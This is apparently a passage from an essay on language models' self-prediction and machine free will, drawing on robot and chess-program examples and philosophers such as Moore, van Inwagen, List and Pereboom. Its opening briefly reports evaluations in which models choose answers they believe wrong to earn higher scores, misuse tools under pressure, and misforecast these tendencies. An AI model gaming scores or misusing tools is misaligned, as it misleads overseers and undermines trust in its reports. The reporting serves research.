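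The lower forecast isn't always the less accurate one. One evaluation measured how often models pick an answer they believe is wrong because it earns a higher score. Working from a description, models forecast their own rate 2 points too low on average and that of AI agents 31 points too high. But in the evaluation of misuse under pressure, their forecasts were too low by 42 points for themselves and 35 for AI agents. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the test results and describe it as exploratory. A model that denies it would misuse a tool is still worth testing.

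### Training that changes what it teaches

Blandfort and Pawar also tried to teach models about their own behaviour. They showed a model several questions of one kind, asked how many out of 100 such questions it would answer with yes, and trained it to give the number measured from its actual answers, such as 83. But the same weights produce both the forecast and the behaviour, so this training can change the behaviour too. The model might then forecast 83, which was correct before the training, but say yes to only 70. Training it again on 70 could change the behaviour again. The process is complete only at a fixed point, where training the model to forecast a figure leaves its behaviour at that figure.

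The measure of this drift was how much more often a model endorsed a behaviour when the endorsing answer was "yes" than when it was "no". Training changed this gap by 0.27 for Llama 3.3 70B but by 0.05 for Gemma 4 31B, which came close to a fixed point in one round.

Training can also make a model easier to predict in general. On the test of demographic bias, the correlation for Gemma's self-reports rose by 0.41. But the average behaviour of other models also predicted Gemma better than before, by 0.12, because training had made it more typical. The remaining gain of 0.29 was specific to Gemma's self-reports. The gain didn't spread to the pushback test, where Gemma's self-reports became less accurate.

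### Do the results conflict?

The positive and negative results mostly concern different abilities. Binder and colleagues tested how well trained models predict their own single short answers, while Blandfort and Pawar tested how well mainly untrained models predict their rates of behavior across many situations. The results agree where the studies are most similar. Untrained models predicted themselves poorly in both, and Binder and colleagues found no self-advantage for sycophancy even after training. Lindsey's experiments concern an internal state that exists while the model is answering, so a model could detect a planted concept and still be unable to predict how often it gives in to users.

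Blandfort and Pawar provided more direct evidence by repeating Binder and colleagues' training on four models. They then asked the same models about their general behaviour:

| Model | Accuracy on single answers, before and after | Correlation of self-reports with behaviour, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.8%, 73.6% | 0.18, 0.19 |
| Qwen3 30B | 34.2%, 70.2% | 0.13, 0.20 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 52.9%, 64.7% | 0.03, −0.03 |
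| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 62.2%, 71.4% | 0.02, 0.04 |

They suggest that a model computes its next answer as it responds, so training only has to connect the model's report to information that is already there. No single computation contains how often the model would give that answer across different situations. Similarly, the delivery robot can find its route by running its planner on this morning's traffic, but it needs a record of many mornings, real or simulated, to calculate how often it takes the tunnel.

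This account does not easily explain the forecasts based on exact items. A model that sees an item could simulate its own answer, yet training on single answers raised these forecasts' correlation only from 0.45 to 0.50 for Llama, and lowered it for Gemma and DeepSeek. The trained skill may be too narrow to help with a slightly different question, or one simulated answer may be a poor guide to a rate that varies from attempt to attempt.

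An experiment that combined the two designs could separate these explanations. Researchers would choose one behaviour, such as giving in to pushback, and train a target model on its own single answers in one version and on its own rates in another. They would then measure each trained target again, train an outside model of similar ability on the new measurements, and test every model on both tasks. If the target beat the outsider on single answers but not on rates, the two bodies of work would be measuring different abilities. If it beat the outsider on both, ordinary models would mainly lack this training. If it did so on neither, the advantage that Binder and colleagues found would probably reflect differences between their models. If the target failed on rates, a linear probe of its activations could show whether the information was missing or present but unreported.

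## Whether a designed machine could have done otherwise

After the delivery robot crosses the bridge, its owner may say that it could have taken the tunnel. The owner is right by McCarthy and Hayes's definition, because different signals on the robot's output lines would have sent it through the tunnel. Before they call an agent free, many philosophers also ask whether the agent itself could have acted otherwise, when its state and inputs had already settled what it would do. Philosophers call this condition alternative possibilities. A machine also has a maker, who may have intended it to choose as it did.

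### "Would have, if it had chosen to"

In *Ethics* (1912), the philosopher G. E. Moore observed that we would often have acted differently if we had chosen differently. He thought we must admit this even if nobody could ever have chosen differently. In the chapter "Free Will", he said he had been using "could have" as shorthand for "could have, if he had chosen". Later philosophers turned this into the conditional analysis, which says that "she could have done it" means "she would have done it if she had chosen to".

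The delivery robot passes this test. If its planner had selected the tunnel, its motors would have taken it there, even if the planner was bound to select the bridge. A robot with jammed steering would fail. The kleptomaniac in Ayer's *Freedom and Necessity* (1954) would also fail, because he steals no matter what he resolves to do. An ordinary thief passes because he would refrain from stealing if he resolved to.

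J. L. Austin argued in 1956 that the analysis is sometimes too strict. A golfer misses a very short putt and is annoyed with himself because he could have holed it. He chose to hole it, tried, and missed, so it isn't true that he would have holed it if he had chosen to. But he still seems right to say that he could have.

The conditional analysis can also count people as able to do things they can't do. In *Cans without Ifs* (1968), Keith Lehrer imagined that someone offers him a bowl of sweets, some of them small, round and red. He has a pathological aversion to the red ones, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. He would take one if he chose to, but he can't bring himself to make that choice. The analysis implies that he could have taken a red sweet, but Lehrer thought it obvious that he couldn't.

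Lehrer used this example to answer Bruce Aune, who had objected to an earlier, more abstract version of the argument. Lehrer had supposed that a man would do something if a condition held (such as his choosing to do it), that he can't do it unless the condition holds, and that the condition doesn't hold. It follows that he can't do it. Aune objected that anyone who accepts the conditional analysis will deny that these suppositions are consistent, because on that analysis the first one means that the man can do it. Lehrer replied that it only had to be logically possible for all three to be true, and he offered the red sweets as an example. If failing to choose something could ever leave a person unable to do it, "would have, if he had chosen" doesn't mean the same as "could have".

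Chisholm's *Human Freedom and the Self* (1964) points out that we can infer "he could have done otherwise" from "he would have done otherwise if he had chosen to" only if we add that he could have chosen to do otherwise.

We can look for this missing fact in a program. Suppose a chess program plays the legal move with the highest score, but a programming error subtracts a million points from the score for castling. The program lists castling whenever it is legal, and the part that moves the pieces would carry it out if the chooser selected it. The conditional analysis therefore implies that the program could have castled. But the chooser would never select castling in a position with any other legal move. We can establish by reading the code that the program is in much the same condition as Lehrer with the red sweets.

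Applying the analysis a second time doesn't help. "It would have selected castling if it had chosen to select castling" refers to an earlier choice that the program doesn't make. If we added a component to make that choice, we would have to ask whether that component could have chosen differently.

### The consequence argument

Peter van Inwagen argues that no analysis of "could have" will reconcile alternative possibilities with determinism. *The Incompatibility of Free Will and Determinism* (1975) presents the argument through the case of a judge who could save a condemned man by raising his hand at time T. The judge thinks calmly, under no pressure from anyone, and keeps his hand down.

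Let P₀ be a complete description of the world at some moment before the agent existed, P a complete description of the world at T, and L all the laws of physics. With the delivery robot in the judge's place, the argument is:

1. If determinism is true, P₀ and L together imply P.
2. If the robot had turned towards the tunnel at T, P would have been false.
3. If so, then if the robot could have turned towards the tunnel, it could have made P false.
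4. If it could have made P false, and P₀ and L together imply P, then it could have made the combination of P₀ and L false.
5. If it could have made that combination false, it could have made L false.
6. It could not have made L false.
7. Therefore, if determinism is true, the robot could not have turned towards the tunnel.

The first premise follows from van Inwagen's definition of determinism. The second and third are true because the world would have been in a different state at T if the robot had turned. The fourth relies on the rule of logic that whatever makes a conclusion false also makes at least one of its premises false. The fifth relies on P₀ describing a time before anyone built the robot, so the robot could have affected only the other part of the combination.

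Van Inwagen defended the sixth premise with an example about the speed of light. Suppose nothing ever travels faster than light, but a physicist could build a machine that would send protons at twice that speed. Then "nothing travels faster than light" is not a law of physics, because a statement that somebody could falsify by experiment isn't a law, even if nobody does the experiment.

*A Strengthening of the Consequence Argument for Incompatibilism* (Gustafsson, 2017) gives a shorter form of the argument, which is roughly that the remote past and the laws of nature imply everything we do, neither is up to us, and so what we do isn't up to us. Van Inwagen made this exact by writing Np for "p is true, and nobody has or ever had any choice about whether p". His main rule, Beta, allows us to infer Nq from Np and N(p → q).

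*How to Make Beta Better* explains that a counterexample forced van Inwagen to revise his interpretation of N. Suppose I leave a fair coin in my pocket when I could have tossed it. Nobody had a choice about whether it failed to land heads, since nobody can make a fair coin land heads. The same is true of tails. Van Inwagen's rules then imply that nobody had a choice about whether the coin landed neither heads nor tails. But I did have a choice, because I could have tossed it.

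The seven-step argument applies to the robot only if determinism is true of the whole world. But the robot's program would determine its route whether or not determinism is true, so we can try a local version of the argument. We replace P₀ with a description of the robot's memory and inputs before eight o'clock, and L with a statement R of how its program responds to them. Together these imply that the robot takes the bridge.

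The sixth premise now needs a different defence, because R isn't a law of physics. Van Inwagen made a similar point about the statement "dogs die if exposed to virus V". Even if this is true of every dog there will ever be, it isn't a law if breeders could have produced an immune breed. An engineer could likewise have made R false by rewriting the robot's program, but the robot could not rewrite it. The robot could have made R false only by taking the tunnel while the program selected the bridge, and we are trying to find out whether it could have done that.

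Defenders of the conditional analysis can try to answer the original argument by replacing each "could have" with "would have, if it had chosen to". Even if determinism is true, the robot would have taken the tunnel if its planner had selected it, so the translated conclusion is false. Since the argument is valid, at least one translated premise must be false too. Van Inwagen anticipated this reply. He had given reasons for each original premise, so he took a false translation of any of them as evidence that the translation is wrong.

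David Lewis offered a more specific reply in 1981. He distinguished the ability to break a law, for example by throwing a stone faster than light, from the ability to do something when, if one did it, a law would have been broken beforehand. Nobody has the first ability, but Lewis thought a determined agent has the second whenever he is free to do something he doesn't do. If the judge had raised his hand, the past would have been the same until shortly before T, when a small event in his brain, which he wouldn't have caused, would have broken the actual laws.

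Similarly, the robot can take the tunnel under McCarthy and Hayes's cut, even though doing so requires a departure from its program. An incompatibilist can accept all this as an account of what engineers need but deny that it describes the ability that matters for freedom. The dispute is then about whether an agent can have the ability to do something it would do only if the past or the laws of nature had been different.

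### Replaying a game and playing similar ones

In a footnote about a golfer who missed a putt, Austin insisted that when the golfer says he could have holed it, he is talking about conditions "as they precisely were". According to Philosophical Disquisitions' *Who's Still Afraid of Determinism? (Part 2)* (2010), Dennett thinks this footnote sums up the incompatibilist view of alternatives. On that view, the golfer could have holed the putt only if he might have done so with every atom in the same place.

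Christopher Taylor and Dennett argued in 2002 that this is the wrong test. In their example, two chess programs on one computer play each other in a long series of games. The programs use a random-number generator, so the games differ. But they note, in a passage quoted in Information Philosopher's *Who's Afraid of Indeterminism?*, that such generators produce the same digits every time the computer restarts. Restarting the computer therefore repeats the same series of games.

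Suppose a chess program loses a game it would have won by castling. If we replay the game exactly, the program makes the same mistake every time, and we learn nothing new about it. Taylor and Dennett proposed looking at similar positions in other games. If the program often castles in those, or would have castled in this one if a single digit from the random-number generator had been different, we have evidence that it could have castled.

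Their test gives more plausible answers than the conditional analysis in the cases of the golfer, the red sweet and the faulty program:

| Case | Would have, if it had chosen to | Would do it in an exact replay of a deterministic world | Does it in similar situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A good golfer misses a short putt | No | No | Yes |
| A man with an aversion doesn't take a red sweet | Yes | No | No |
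| A program with the scoring error doesn't castle | Yes | No | No |
| A normal program rejects castling in favour of a better move | Yes | No | Yes |

The delivery robot passes as well. It took the tunnel on 15 of the last 300 mornings, and would have taken it this morning if traffic on the bridge had been a little heavier.

The difficulty is deciding which situations are similar. A program may castle in most positions where its king is exposed, but never when it also has less than a second left on its clock. If it had half a second left in the game it lost, whether it could have castled depends on whether we hold the clock fixed. If we hold everything fixed, we get the exact replay again. A programmer can choose what to hold fixed according to her purpose. She would vary the clock to decide whether the program needs a better scoring rule, and hold it fixed to decide whether the program needs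 a faster processor.

An incompatibilist will reply that the test shows the golfer is generally good at short putts, which nobody doubted, but not whether he could have holed this one. Julian Baggini accepts part of this. In a passage quoted in Why Evolution Is True's *Julian Baggini on free will* (2022), he writes that in one sense it is never literally true that we could have done otherwise, but that the thought is neither meaningless nor useless. The thought may lead the golfer to practise. Taylor and Dennett would say that it is also true, because nobody who says "I could have holed it" can check an exact replay or has any use for one.

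### Options at the level of the agent

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, agrees that free will requires alternative possibilities but looks for them elsewhere. His account has three conditions. The system must be an intentional agent, which acts on states such as beliefs and desires to pursue its goals. It must have alternative possibilities, meaning different actions it could take. And it must have causal control, meaning that its intentional states make the difference to what it does. The action would not have happened without the intention, and the same intention would still have produced it in slightly different circumstances.

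The Sokoban experiment by Bush, Chung and colleagues is a good example of testing for causal control, because changing the network's internal plan often changed its route.

List's second condition seems to exclude any deterministic program. He answers that a system can be deterministic under one description and indeterministic under another. A computer's micro-state, a full description of its memory at one moment, determines its next micro-state. Its macro-state, a description in terms of beliefs and goals, leaves out most of that detail, so many micro-states fit the same macro-state. An action is possible in a macro-state if at least one of those micro-states leads to that action.

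Suppose we describe the delivery robot as standing at the depot gate at eight o'clock, about to choose a route. A million states of its memory might fit this description, with perhaps 950,000 leading to the bridge and 50,000 to the tunnel. Each state leads to only one route, but the description is consistent with both, so at this level of description the robot can take either.

This kind of possibility is very common. The description "the coin is in the air" is consistent with both heads and tails, yet coins don't have free will. List can exclude the coin because it isn't an intentional agent. It is harder for him to explain how an agent with clear reasons could do otherwise. Suppose we add to the robot's macro-state that it expects the bridge to take 12 minutes and the tunnel 15, and that it wants the shorter journey. Nearly every micro-state that fits this description leads to the bridge.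 The added details are beliefs and desires, so they belong to the level of description that List says we should use. An agent that reliably acts on its reasons may therefore have only one possible action once we describe those reasons.

List discusses a similar case when he explains why free will doesn't require unpredictability. He dislikes alcohol and always orders a non-alcoholic drink, so friends who know this can predict his order. He says he still has a choice, because the order is up to him and he could do otherwise. That seems right, but counting micro-states doesn't explain why he has a choice if his preference is part of the macro-state. He also argues that explaining somebody's behaviour by reasons presupposes that they had options. We explain why the robot took the bridge by saying that it had two routes, compared them, and selected the faster one. We couldn't explain its behaviour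 this way if it had only one route.

### Whether a useful explanation makes the options real

Dennett held that if we can usefully predict something's behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it, then by definition it has them. List finds this definition too dependent on the observer. He treats a successful explanation as evidence, just as the success of theories about gravity is evidence that gravity exists. If we can explain a system best by treating it as an agent that chooses among options, we have good reason to think it is one.

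This evidence is better for some parts of the explanation than for others. If the tunnel had collapsed at half past seven without the robot knowing, "It took the bridge because it expected the tunnel to be slower" would still be the correct explanation, though the robot could not have gone through the tunnel. The success of the explanation shows that the robot represented two routes and compared them. To find out whether both were open, we have to look at the tunnel. List could reply that the robot was choosing between setting off for the bridge and setting off for the tunnel, and that it could have done either. But somebody would still have to check this, for example by testing its steering.

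List would attribute free will to a system that is too complex for anyone to explain in practice without mentioning its goals and choices. He does not attribute it to every program that compares options. We can describe a chess computer as choosing the best move, but List thinks we can describe it equally well, and by some standards more simply, as a fixed rule that takes each position to the next one. He therefore sees no need to call the computer an agent that chooses.

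List's treatment of the chess computer is insecure because, as he concedes in a footnote, we may not have removed the choice from the description if we need the computer's measure of a good move to state the fixed rule. The alternative is a table listing the move for every position, which nobody could write for chess. Relying on what is feasible in practice is also a problem. If researchers developed tools that let them explain a language model's behaviour step by step without mentioning goals, the model would still work exactly as before. List treats explanations only as evidence, so he can say that the researchers would have changed the evidence but not the model's freedom. He would then need to explain what that freedom consists in, apart from our need to mention it.

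### How much to ask for

List aimed to set out criteria and did not claim that any current system meets them. He describes two similar views. Maier (2023) argued that AI systems can have free will because we can apply decision theory to them and treat them as agents that choose. Martela (2025) went further and argued that agents built on large language models already have "functional free will", which he distinguished from "physical free will". List rejects that distinction because it makes functional free will sound second-rate, and he thinks free will was never a physical notion.

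Other authors require more. Farnsworth (2017) thought the main obstacle for present robots is that they are not "Kantian wholes", a term for things such as living organisms, whose parts exist by means of one another and for the sake of the whole. A delivery robot's battery doesn't depend on the wheels for its existence, since a factory made both. This difference between robots and animals has no obvious bearing on whether the robot could have taken the tunnel.

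Floridi and Sanders (2004) reserved free will for beings with special internal states, which only humans and perhaps superhuman beings have. But they also said that some artificial agents could have acted differently if they had chosen differently, and could have chosen differently because they interact with their surroundings and adapt to them, which is nearly all that List requires. Blum and Blum (2022) defined free will as the ability to violate physics, which no machine has and, as far as anyone knows, no person has. But they defined exercising free will as choosing between two or more options, which they thought a suitably built machine can do.

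These authors disagree less about machines than their conclusions suggest. Blum and Blum deny free will to a machine that List might say has it, but all three would describe the machine as selecting one of several options by a process that obeys physics. They still differ on what to call this, and on whether the label should also settle questions about blame.

### A machine that does otherwise when challenged

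A designer could also try to build the ability to do otherwise directly into a machine. *A Model of Free Will for Artificial Entities* (Sanchis, 2018) counts an agent as having free will if it can make a predictable choice and then immediately replace it with a random one. In the paper's example, an agent has to travel up to ten kilometres and normally drives in rain, cycles under a grey sky and walks in fine weather. On a fine day, something may trigger a switch, and the agent then picks at random among driving, cycling, walking and staying where it is. The agent does otherwise on some days, but it has no reason for the action it ends up with, so it has less control over its journey than it would without the switch.

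In *A deterministic model of the free will phenomenon*, the physicist Hadley models free will without using chance. He argues that unpredictability is no test of free will, because clockwork can be unpredictable. A box of ten cogs, each with ten settings, has ten billion internal states, and someone who can't see inside will not guess what it does next. He proposes testing an agent instead by challenging it to do something rare that has no value to it or even harms it. For example, we might ask a right-handed person to sign with the left hand, or a visitor from space to go close to a fire.

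Hadley's agent passes because it has an extra goal, which he calls independence, that it satisfies by responding to challenges. If signing with the right hand is worth 10 points to the agent and signing with the left is worth 2, it always uses its right hand. When somebody asks whether it has to, signing with the left hand also satisfies independence. If that is worth 9 points, the left hand now scores 11 and the agent switches. If the agent can also challenge itself and record the results, it will report that it can do otherwise, and its records will support this.

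The agent's behaviour is evidence of flexibility, as in Taylor and Dennett's test. It doesn't show that the agent could have used its left hand when nobody challenged it, because the challenge changes the situation. The test also fails to distinguish independence from obedience. A language model that follows instructions will generally do something unusual when a user asks it to, so it would pass by obeying. Hadley predicts that people will attribute free will to agents with the independence goal but not to those without it, and he suggests testing this with cartoon characters, which would measure what people believe about the characters.

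### Being built to choose as one does

So far the difficulty has been determinism, which would affect people as much as machines. Samuel's objection to machine will was about design. To reassure readers who feared that determinism makes them prisoners of fate, Ayer argued in part that nobody has arranged the future. This may be false for a designed machine, since an engineer may have arranged for the robot to take the bridge.

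According to Chisholm, if a hypnotist causes a man to shoot somebody, the man couldn't have prevented it and isn't responsible. Chisholm thought the same is true when no one else arranges the shot and the man's own beliefs and desires cause it, unless he is responsible for having them. He concluded that in a free action the man himself, and no earlier event, causes at least one event, probably in his brain. No event in a deterministic machine could fit that description, because each of the machine's states follows from the one before.

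In 2001, Derk Pereboom developed the comparison with manipulation into a four-case argument. In each case, a man called Plum thinks it over, kills a woman for selfish reasons, and meets the usual compatibilist conditions for acting freely. In the first case, neuroscientists control his reasoning from moment to moment. In the second, they programmed him at the start of his life to reason selfishly. In the third, his family and community trained him to reason that way when he was too young to resist. In the fourth, he grew up normally in a deterministic world. Pereboom argued that Plum isn't responsible in the first case, that no difference between one case and the next could make him responsible, and that he therefore isn't responsible in the fourth.

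In Alfred Mele's zygote argument, published in 2006, the designer doesn't interfere with the agent after creating him. A goddess called Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She knows the state of a deterministic universe and all its laws, so she can work out which zygote will grow into a man, Ernie, who will bring the event about. She assembles that zygote, and Ernie grows up rational and self-controlled. He does what she wanted because he judges it best. If Diana's planning means that Ernie isn't free, and his origin doesn't differ in any way that matters from everybody else's in a deterministic world, then nobody in such a world is free.

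Compatibilists have answered these arguments in three main ways. Some say that Plum in the first case isn't a proper agent, because his decisions would change whenever the neuroscientists' wishes did. Others, including John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, hold that a responsible person must have made his decision-making process his own over the course of his life, which manipulation can prevent. Michael McKenna accepts that the cases are alike but reasons in the opposite direction. He argues that it isn't obvious that an ordinary man in a deterministic world lacks responsibility, so it isn't obvious that Plum lacks it in the earlier cases either, provided that he meets all the compatibilist conditions.

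The appeal to personal history would count against a machine whose way of choosing was already complete when it left the factory. But an agent can't be required to have controlled everything that shaped it. As List points out, courts don't require this of anyone, and nobody could meet the requirement.

A machine's origin doesn't seem to affect whether it could have done otherwise. Suppose two delivery robots have identical programs and bodies. An engineer designed the first to take the bridge this morning, as Diana planned Ernie's action. The second came out of an automatic training process, and nobody planned what it would do this morning. Both robots make the same comparison and take the bridge. They have the same alternatives, whether we apply the conditional analysis, similar situations, List's conditions or McCarthy and Hayes's cut. An engineer's intention doesn't add or remove options,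 although it may explain the robot's preferences.

### When the maker can foresee or revise the choice

An engineer who only foresees the robot's choice has no more effect on it than a stranger who makes the same forecast. Ayer made this point about people, arguing that being predictable is different from being constrained. Foresight does affect the engineer's responsibility, however. If she knew that the robot would drive through a crowded market and released it anyway, she bears more responsibility than an engineer who had no way of knowing.

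The engineer's power to revise the robot's choice can change what the robot is able to do. Suppose she watches the planner and would raise its estimate for the tunnel whenever it was about to select that route. This morning the planner selects the bridge on its own, so she does nothing. The robot made its usual comparison, but it couldn't have taken the tunnel, because she would have stepped in. Harry Frankfurt used such a case in 1969 to argue that a person can be responsible for an action even if he couldn't have avoided it. List's account of freedom requires alternative possibilities, so the engineer's readiness to intervene counts against the robot's freedom. For a philosopher who agrees with Frankfurt, her readiness makes no difference as long as she doesn't act.

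If the engineer does act, the robot's choice depends on her wishes at the time. Suppose that at 7:59 she raises the bridge estimate from 12 minutes to 20 because she wants the robot to take the tunnel. The robot still compares two numbers and selects the smaller, so its estimates still determine its route. But the route no longer depends on the traffic, and anyone who wants to change it has to persuade her. This resembles Plum's first case. Mele's Diana case is different because, after Diana has made the zygote, Ernie responds to what he learns about the world, even though she foresaw all of it.

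Many real machines fall between these cases. Their makers can't foresee most individual choices, as Turing pointed out, but they can retrain the machine after seeing what it does, which gives them control over its later choices but not over those it has already made.

Whether the robot itself deserves blame is a further question. List holds that free will is necessary for moral responsibility but not sufficient, since a responsible agent must also be capable of moral thought. In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), Peter Strawson described how we stop resenting someone when we learn that he is a small child, that he acted under hypnosis or that somebody has systematically perverted his mind. This changes how we see him, not only how we see the injury he caused. We have no reason to resent a delivery robot that doesn't understand injury, whoever designed it. If a future machine did understand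 what it was doing to people, having been built would not be enough to excuse it, unless being built also excuses Ernie. Its maker could also be responsible, particularly if she had foreseen the harm and kept the power to prevent it.
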